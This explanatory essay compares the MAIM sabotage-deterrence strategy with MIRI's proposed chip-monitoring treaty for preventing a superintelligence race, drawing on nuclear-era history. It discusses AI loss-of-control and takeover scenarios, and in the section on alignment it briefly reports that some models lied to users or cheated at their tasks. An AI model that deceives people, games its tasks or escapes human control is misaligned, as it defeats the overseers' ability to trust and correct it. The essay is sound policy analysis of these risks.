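# Threatened sabotage or a chip treaty: two strategies for stopping a race to superintelligence

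## Superintelligence, AI chips and two nuclear-era strategies

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many AI companies say they intend to, and governments increasingly treat it as a national security matter. Two proposals for preventing a race between states to build it appeared in 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rival powers can hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks is an AI-safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues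 (2025) drafted a treaty that would monitor the world's AI chips and ban large training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

Both groups took their models from the nuclear age, so the history of that age matters here almost as much as the technology does.

### What a rival's project threatens

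A state that expects a rival to build superintelligence may fear that the rival will control it and gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly". An AI that speeds up every kind of military research could give its owner sensors that find nuclear submarines, or a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike, and leave other states subject to the owner's will. The state may also fear that the rival will fail to control the AI. That would endanger everyone, including the builder, because an AI that can out-think its makers might pursue aims of its own and people might have no way to stop it.

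Easing one fear does little to ease the other, because a rival that gets better at controlling its AI is less likely to cause a shared catastrophe but more likely to end up in charge.

The two groups weigh these fears differently. Scher and colleagues worry mostly about loss of control. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. For their treaty, they define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues need only one of the two fears to hold, since either gives a state reason to interfere.

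A worried state also can't escape the problem by stopping its own work. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, with nobody enforcing a pause elsewhere, the next-closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The pace could also change abruptly. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. In AI-assisted research, people still direct the work. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think a state that started such a recursion at full speed would most likely lose control of it. This is a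 judgement, and they concede that nobody can safely run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages.

### Why both proposals turn on chips

Governments can keep track of AI chips more easily than ideas or software that fits on a disk. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of these specialised processors, housed in data centres. The chips are expensive (16 of Nvidia's H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues), and few firms can make them. Most of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, home of the leading manufacturer, TSMC.

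Rules about chips need units for measuring computation and hardware. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number a training run uses measures the size of the run. Engineers use similar abbreviations for operations per second, a measure of speed. An H100-equivalent is an amount of AI hardware with the computing power of one H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format.

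The shortest time a training run can take is the amount of computation it needs divided by the speed of the hardware. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 128 years for this, and sixteen would need eight years. Ten thousand would finish in under five days, or in about nine and a half at half their rated speed, which is closer to what developers achieve in practice. Anyone who wants a frontier model soon therefore has to gather many chips in one place or link them together.

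AI developers also rely on better algorithms, which let them reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the same chips can do more every year. But algorithms, unlike chips, aren't physical objects that inspectors can count or saboteurs can break. Hendrycks and colleagues liken chips to uranium, a scarce physical material that governments in the 1940s could fight over and regulate.

### The attempt at international control in 1946

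When the Second World War ended, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that atomic energy needed international control, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission that would work out how. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet diplomats insisted as a condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, whereas most members of the General Assembly leaned towards Washington. The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over the same issue the following year.

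To settle its own position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March 1946, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

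The consultants rejected their first idea, a ban on atomic weapons policed by international inspectors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that this kind of inspection held "no promise of adequate security". A plant that makes fuel for power can also make explosive for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant has to judge what the government means to do with it. The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would itself carry out every activity they considered intrinsically dangerous. It would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep everything else, including most research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence and with light inspection.

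If only an international authority may lawfully own dangerous plants, any plant run by a nation is a violation, and inspectors don't have to guess its purpose. The authority's scientists would run plants and do research themselves, so they would also know the field well enough to recognise misuse. The consultants wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world. A country that seized those on its own soil would then reveal its intentions while others still had facilities with which to respond. The plan offered warning that a country was trying to build a bomb, though it could not make building one impossible.

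The order of steps was delicate, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the first, which was for the authority to get control of raw materials before it did anything else of consequence. The consultants left negotiators to decide when the United States would give up its production plants, weapons laboratory, bombs and secrets. They told their own government that the American monopoly would fade within five to twenty years whatever happened, and that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed during the transition, because the existing plants would still be on American soil. The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read that passage too.

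Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents, to present the plan. Baruch kept nearly all of it but added enforcement. According to the Department of Energy's historians, the consultants had deliberately left enforcement out because terms for punishing violators would have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought a treaty without punishment was worth very little. On 14 June, he gave the UN Atomic Energy Commission the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). In it, he listed five offences, from illegal possession of a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. He asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" and said no state should be able to veto them.

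He justified this by how quickly a country could make a bomb. Another country might need several years starting from nothing, but one that seized an authority plant could do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Security Council members could easily spend that long arguing. Baruch promised that once an adequate system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. F. G. Gosling's official history *The Manhattan Project* (1999) describes a sequence in which each American reduction came only after the matching stage of international control was in place.

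Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a plan that reversed the order of the steps. According to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, his draft convention would have governments outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and pass laws with severe penalties for violations within six months. Measures to check compliance would come afterwards. Gromyko also refused any change to the veto. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

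So each side asked the other to go first. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium deposits and atomic work to an international staff while the United States still held bombs, under the American timetable. The Soviet timetable required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone could inspect a Soviet laboratory. The United States was demobilising its own army at the time and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

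On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report based on the American principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Peter Kihss (1946), in the New York Herald Tribune's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan*, called the vote a triumph for Baruch and described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement. The two sides' stated positions had moved closer, since Gromyko now accepted that the inspecting bodies could make ordinary decisions by majority. But the commission could only send its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

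Later evidence suggests that the obstacles went beyond the veto. For the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway read the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. He found that in November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control and inspection bodies within the Security Council system, a few weeks after a scientific adviser had complained that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a coherent counter-proposal helped him deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

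American officials heard much the same at the time. According to the Department of Energy's historians, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The veto clause probably did some harm too. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already calling it "unrealistic" in private on the day of the speech. Dropping it might have produced a friendlier vote, but probably not a treaty, because Stalin meant to have a bomb and Washington never considered concessions on the overall design.

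### Deterrence and the protection of vulnerability

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly that a few people in the West had talked of preserving by force. From then on, each government had to plan for an enemy that could retaliate.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. At the end of the 1950s, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, where the adversary expects to suffer if it acts, from deterrence by denial, where it expects to fail. A strong army dug in along a border deters by denial, because an invader can see that the invasion would fail. A threat to bomb the invader's cities deters by punishment, because the bombing would hurt the invader but would not stop its tanks.

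Denial and punishment also fail in different ways. Denial depends on the defender's capabilities, which an attacker can study and perhaps find a way around. Punishment fails, however large the victim's weapons, if the attacker doesn't believe the victim will retaliate. The attacker may doubt the threat because, once the harm is done, retaliating may bring the victim no benefit and invite further destruction.

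Nuclear weapons made denial very difficult, since even a handful that got through would be ruinous, and both superpowers came to rely on punishment. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, described the resulting technical problem in his 1959 essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror". A state can deter an attack only with weapons it could still fire after a surprise attack. If its bombers sit on a few known airfields, an enemy can hope to destroy them in a morning, and in a crisis both sides have reason to attack before they lose the chance. A state has a secure second strike if its forces can survive the first attack and retaliate. Over the 1960s the United States and then the Soviet Union acquired one by putting missiles in hardened silos and on submarines.

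Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, judged by the end of his tenure that the certain ability to kill roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack. The strategist Donald Brennan, a critic of the idea, coined the acronym because he thought it fitting. MAD describes a situation better than a policy, because American war plans continued to target Soviet forces as well as cities.

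Under MAD, missile defences can make a first strike more likely. Suppose that two states have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a system that can shoot down 90. If the other state launches all its warheads in a surprise attack, 910 get through, so the system is nearly useless. But if the system's owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's warheads on the ground, the enemy can fire back only 100. The system stops 90 of those, and ten get through. Because the system protects its owner much better when the owner attacks first, the other state has reason to build more missiles or to fire early.

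That reasoning lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. Each country promised not to defend its national territory against ballistic missiles, except at two sites with no more than 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and other means of surveillance, and promised not to interfere with the other's. In effect, the two governments gave up denial, leaving most of their own people exposed, so that neither would have to doubt its power to punish an attack.

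Many people found this reliance on mutual vulnerability perverse, and some found it immoral. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete by intercepting them. Despite heavy spending, it never produced such a shield. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but it and Russia remained vulnerable to each other because neither could build a defence that would stop an arsenal the size of the other's.

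### Inspection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Deterrence between two superpowers did nothing to keep other countries from building bombs, so governments returned to a more modest form of international control. A conference at the United Nations approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals and promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while all other members renounce nuclear weapons, accept inspection, and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA owns none of the plants it inspects and agrees the details of inspection with each country separately, so the arrangement is closer to what the consultants of 1946 rejected than to what they proposed. The members nonetheless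 extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and 191 states have joined it. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without ever signing, and North Korea signed, left and built its own.

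## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can prevent a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival could control it, so those states have reason to stop the project before it finishes. They also have the means, because data centres are vulnerable to spies, hackers and, as a last resort, missiles. A government that understands this will expect to lose whatever it spends on a bid for dominance, so it will hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

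The name echoes mutual assured destruction, and the paper includes a table of nuclear parallels. Hendrycks played down the likeness in a Lawfare podcast that month, saying he had chosen the acronym largely as an allusion (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). The argument therefore has to rest on facts about AI rather than on the nuclear comparison.

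### Why rivals would interfere, and why that might deter

Either of the two fears gives other states a motive to interfere. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, predicts in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025) that they would probably threaten or carry out preventive sabotage.

Not every dangerous AI would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an AI with expert knowledge of virology would worry superpowers mainly because terrorists might get hold of it, which would give the superpowers a reason to cooperate. An AI that undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate would give that state a much stronger reason to sabotage it.

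A rival would also have to interfere early. Hendrycks imagined a state starting an intelligence recursion that might produce a superintelligence about a year later. If other states waited until the system was finished, they would face an opponent they could no longer coerce.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that interfering with a rival's AI project would be fairly easy. Hendrycks pointed out that satellites would detect the construction of a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. He called the United States "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence where AI is concerned. He said that more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals and that Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives at home, though he was careful not to call any of them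 spies. Critics dispute how long AI projects will stay this exposed.

Whether a government that expects sabotage holds back depends on how likely it thinks sabotage is and how much it values success. Suppose it thinks an undisturbed bid for superintelligence would have an even chance of success, and it values success at ten times the cost of the project. On average, the bid returns five times its cost. If the government believes that rivals would wreck the project nine times out of ten, the average return falls to half the cost. The bid stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage passes 80%. A government that valued success at a hundred times the cost would keep going until that chance passed 98%. These numbers are invented, but they show why advocates of deterrence care so much about making the threat reliable: a state that values superintelligence highly enough will gamble on even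 a small chance that its rivals will fail or decide not to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They mean that states now have the motive and the means for sabotage, and that the standoff will take hold once governments recognise their situation. A treaty would have to be negotiated at length because it binds only the states that join, but a state can sabotage a project without its owner's agreement. The Center for AI Safety adds that the threat alone might be enough.

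Hendrycks claimed less in the podcast. He told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China currently talked in these terms. He expected that to change as more decision-makers came to believe that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade, a view that Schmidt calls the San Francisco school. So "already" refers to what states could do and would have reason to do, and doesn't mean that they had started making threats.

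### The escalation ladder

Cold War strategists used "escalation ladder" to mean a series of increasingly severe actions that a state can take in a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a five-rung ladder for AI. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

The least escalatory step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is. Spying damages nothing, but without it, a state has no good way to tell a threatening project from a harmless one.

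The next option is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a project so that the resulting AI performs worse than its makers expected. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. AI developers can't fully predict how a training run will turn out even without interference, so they may blame a poor result on bad luck.

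If secrecy is too limiting, a state can launch an overt cyberattack that disables a data centre or the services it relies on. The victim is bound to notice, so the attack warns it as well as setting it back.

Physical strikes on data centres would be a further escalation. The authors expect that some leaders would consider a strike if everything else had failed, because those leaders would think it worse to let a single actor risk dominating or destroying the world. But the authors think strikes are probably unnecessary. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that strikes would be extremely escalatory and "pretty needless", since milder methods can stop a project.

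The most severe step is wider hostilities. A state might threaten things its rival values that have nothing to do with AI, or start moving up the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict, and the dispute would then be about whether to go to war.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. They present the ladder as a forecast of what threatened states would do, and say they want to make the result less dangerous. But their wording has varied. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary that Hendrycks posted on 5 March 2025, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while the corresponding passage in the paper describes states threatening sabotage. The difference matters because a successful threat leaves every data centre running, and deterrence has failed if a state has to carry its threat out. However, a threat that no state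 would carry out doesn't deter, so Hendrycks and colleagues can't recommend the threat without also wanting states to be able and willing to act on it.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Left alone, a world of mutual sabotage could easily go wrong, so the authors propose several measures to keep it stable.

They want the AI powers to make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance. If a large Chinese data centre lost power during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might take it for the opening of a wider war. Beijing would have some basis for reading the attack as limited to that project if both governments had already discussed which AI projects would provoke which responses. Each side's readiness to act also has to be common knowledge, or a government might start a forbidden project believing that its rival was bluffing.

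A state that can only protest or launch a missile strike may end up launching the strike. Hendrycks therefore wants the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI programmes and disabling them with cyberattacks.

Building data centres far from cities would limit the harm to bystanders. Hendrycks borrows the Cold War idea of "city avoidance", under which the nuclear powers would aim at each other's military bases instead of cities. If a data centre is remote and draws its power from a plant that no city depends on, a state can disable it without cutting off power to homes and hospitals. The victim would then have less reason to retaliate.

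The authors also want states not to fortify their AI projects. A government that starts moving its chips into bunkers appears to be preparing a bid for dominance, and its rivals may attack before the work is finished. Similar reasoning led the superpowers to limit missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks applies this reasoning to secrecy as well. He told Frazier and colleagues that keeping a superpower's spies out of the AI companies would take many years, make the companies less competitive and make the situation less stable. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allow one another to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

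Inspections would help states distinguish a data centre used to develop superintelligence from one that only serves customers, so that they don't attack the second kind. But a human inspector who studied enough code to be sure would also learn commercial and military secrets. The authors suggest using an AI inspector instead. It would examine the code and activity inside the facility and report only whether the operator was keeping to the agreed limits. They admit this is speculative. The owner would have to trust the AI not to leak secrets, and the rival would have to trust that the owner couldn't fool it.

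A joint off-switch would go further by letting more than one state shut a project down, so a worried rival could stop dangerous work without sabotaging it. But each government would have to give its main competitor power over some of its most valuable machines, which is a lot to ask of states that are threatening to sabotage each other. Governments can threaten sabotage without negotiating, but they would have to negotiate to install joint off-switches or admit inspectors.

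### Keeping chips from rogue actors

Threats of sabotage work only on people who weigh consequences and have something to lose. Hendrycks calls terrorists, and leaders who are reckless or don't much care about surviving, "rogue actors". If they obtained large numbers of AI chips, even a clear escalation ladder would not restrain them. The paper therefore pairs deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors. A third part of the strategy, competitiveness, includes using AI in the military and making chips at home, so that the United States doesn't depend on factories in Taiwan that China might seize or blockade.

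Under the plan, governments would treat high-end chips rather like the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons, keeping track of them, monitoring shipments and stopping smugglers. Exporters would need licences, and officials would check that chips were where their owners said they were. Software built into the chips could also confirm their location and stop them working if somebody moved them without permission. Hendrycks argued that advanced chips, at $30,000 or more apiece, are few and valuable enough for this to be practical.

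Rogue actors could also steal a finished model. Training produces a list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. The Center for AI Safety says that developers must guard weights like classified intelligence. It says they must also build in safeguards that stop malicious customers from getting help with a weapon, as DNA-synthesis companies do by screening orders for dangerous sequences. The advice on guarding weights is in tension with Hendrycks's view that security strong enough to shut out a superpower would be destabilising. The two recommendations are compatible only if a company can keep out terrorists and criminals but not a major intelligence service.

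Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate here even while threatening each other's larger projects, since both are vulnerable to engineered diseases and to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Frazier asked him whether China might let militants in the Middle East have advanced AI to draw the United States into a war. Hendrycks thought that would be imprudent because advanced capabilities tend to come together, so a government that gave militants an AI for one purpose would find it difficult to withhold the AI's other capabilities.

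Only the threat of sabotage would limit how many chips the superpowers themselves could own or what they could train with them.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal with three alternatives, one of which they call the hands-off strategy. Its supporters want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies wouldn't have to test whether a model could help build weapons, manufacturers could sell chips to anyone who could pay, and developers could publish the weights of their best models. The supporters argue that restrictions would slow American companies down and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues find this indefensible as national security policy. An attacker who uses AI to design a virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders would have to protect whole populations. Developers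 also can't recall a model after publishing it.

They reject a voluntary moratorium for a different reason. Under this plan, countries would stop developing AI either immediately or once tests revealed a dangerous ability, such as expert hacking. But militaries want the ability to hack, so the test result meant to trigger a pause might instead encourage governments to continue. Even if countries signed a treaty, each would suspect the others of continuing in secret, and without a way to check or a threat of force, they would probably all carry on. This argument has much less force against a treaty with inspectors and penalties, which Scher and colleagues proposed eight months later.

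The monopoly strategy is for a single project to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would see such a project coming and would not wait to find out whether the Americans meant to dominate it or were about to lose control of the AI. In the podcast Hendrycks added that the American lead had shrunk, so Washington could no longer assume it would win the race even if nobody interfered. He and his colleagues also mention a cooperative version, which they liken to the Baruch Plan. An international consortium would lead AI development, but they say this idea has attracted less interest from policymakers.

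### How the authors want the standoff to end

MAIM postpones superintelligence without ruling it out. The hope in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states will use the delay to prepare, and that several states will jointly supervise any eventual attempt at an intelligence recursion. The paper calls for this recursion to go slowly, under people who will accept very little risk, and for governments to agree beforehand on how to share the benefits.

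A state with a guaranteed share of the benefits would have less reason to fear domination and so less reason to sabotage the project. The slow pace would reduce the fear of losing control, since supervisors would have time to examine each generation of AI before it designed the next. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states would block a bid for superintelligence except on terms like these, and that such terms would come "much later on". In the meantime, he expects the powers to keep competing in areas such as robotics, chips and drones, where one side's success would not suddenly overturn the balance of power.

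The authors have worked out this ending in much less detail than the ladder. They don't settle which states would supervise or who could call a halt, and they don't explain how the supervisors would decide that the next step was safe. A government that objected to the others' decision would presumably fall back on threatening sabotage.

### What Hendrycks and Khoja added in September 2025

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. In a note attached to one copy, Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, wrote that the essay perhaps makes a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper.

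The essay distinguishes MAIM from MAD more sharply. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, so it needs weapons that can survive one and must know who launched it. MAIM instead has a state disrupt a rival's project before the project can be used against it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur. A developer that expects its project to fail has reason to hold back even if it will never learn who sabotaged it.

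They also make a stronger moral claim, that states could regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They concede that few people currently see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect opinion to change, as it did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is still a prediction about what other governments will accept, and if a state acted on it too soon, most of the world might regard that state as the aggressor.

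The March paper described intelligence recursion as the most likely route to both dominance and disaster. The September essay explicitly treats it as a redline, meaning an activity that a state says, or lets others infer, will provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation without human direction. They agree with critics that a threshold as vague as "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be useless, but they don't think redlines have to be precise. They point out that the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would trigger a response. Critics doubt that anyone would detect a recursion in time.

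Perhaps the most important change is that Hendrycks and Khoja consider MAIM worthwhile even if it only slows a race down. This is easier to achieve than the stalemate of the March paper, but it offers less protection. Critics had argued that a determined government would race anyway, because sabotage would leave it no worse off than giving up voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would do this, but they argue that the threat would still be useful if it did. If rivals reserve their worst threats for recursion, a racing state has reason to choose safer methods. It would also have to move money from research to protecting its data centres. And if it ignored every warning and request for talks, other states would know that it was determined to race.

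MAIM's proponents ask critics to compare it with what would happen without it. A state that can't see into a rival's project may attack too early whether or not anyone has described a deterrence regime. Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Some critics reply that organising the threat of sabotage would make escalation more likely.

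Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope MAIM will hold "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to push reluctant governments towards it.

Hendrycks has since turned to other subjects. The two later articles on AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks* page, which runs to September 2026, are about rules for AI agents and the influence of utilitarian ethics at AI companies. Schmidt still talks about the danger that MAIM is meant to contain. In The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt* (2026), a podcast transcript from March, he discussed what he now calls the San Francisco consensus, which includes the expectation that AI will start recursively improving itself within a few years.

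## The case for a treaty that puts AI chips under monitoring

Hendrycks and Khoja treat the threat of sabotage as a stopgap until states can agree on limits they can verify. Scher and colleagues want states to negotiate those limits now. They argue that nobody should build a superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they expect a ban without checks to fail, so much of their treaty covers how governments would check on one another.

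### Why they want to stop before the danger is clear

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues don't expect developers to solve it before they build superintelligence. An automated training process, not an engineer, sets the hundreds of billions or more numerical weights that determine a modern AI's behaviour. Nobody can work out from these weights why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. By late 2025 developers had not solved even much easier problems. Users could still trick leading models into giving answers the makers had tried to prevent, and some models lied to users or cheated at their tasks. The hardest problems may appear only when an AI is so capable that people can't recover from a mistake.

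The authors offer this as a reason for doubt and don't claim to prove it. They base the policy on a weaker premise, that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their institute, MIRI, is more pessimistic. Its *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who finds that exaggerated could still accept the 10% argument, but to support the treaty they would also have to believe that it would greatly reduce the risk and that its drawbacks would be tolerable.

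In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared continuing to develop AI until the danger is plainer to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Developers likewise can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

A late ban would also be harder to police. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models probably could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could let people keep using them and concentrate on preventing new ones. If developers first trained a model that could automate AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what every copy of it was doing, which they warned could be impossible. While a ban was delayed, more chips would spread around the world, and governments might start building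 secret data centres.

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AIs do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be dangerous. People would also need a way to get honest work out of an AI they don't yet know how to align. The researchers accept that the companies' plan might succeed if companies became far more cautious, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

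They would consider lifting the ban once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need controls against misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope for a jointly supervised project, but the two groups disagree about what should restrain states in the meantime.

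Scher and colleagues don't think promises would be enough. If governments only invited owners to register their chips, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Either might resume work for fear that the other had never stopped.

### How the proposal developed

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted an early version of such a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, rehearse halting an illegal training run, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. Miotti expected the limits to fall as algorithms improved. But the draft included no measures to slow the research behind those improvements, and it left creating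 an inspection agency to later negotiations.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A much fuller draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book. It kept the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, added restrictions on research, and required states to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. MIRI's staff were unsure where to set the limit for clusters. Scher had put it at eight H100s in his August talk, and according to a note in the draft treaty, 16 is twice the limit that the book describes as clearly safe.

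The book's draft would have created an International Superintelligence Agency under a 15-member council that would decide most matters by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat. The November agreement by Scher and colleagues instead has an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China and which can act only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body sets standards and collects declarations, and either country can veto its decisions.

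With this change, the United States and China no longer have to fear that other countries will outvote them, but either can block an inspection on its own territory. A majority of the larger council could have ordered a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, whereas the November agreement requires consensus. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, whose independent monitoring the agreement protects.

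MIRI left the limits and the two-country council unchanged in its May 2026 summary.

### Finding the chips and gathering them together

Under the November agreement, governments would start by locating the chips that already exist. Owners of any cluster above the 16-chip threshold would have to report it, and officials would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records and inspect suspicious sites. Foreign governments would check the results using inspectors, satellites and spies.

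Scher and colleagues want to monitor the biggest clusters first because those could be used to break the rules soonest. By their figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, while 1,000 would need about twelve days. Monitoring would begin at every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the day the treaty took effect, at those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and at those above 100 by the hundredth. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so this schedule would cover the bulk of them quickly.

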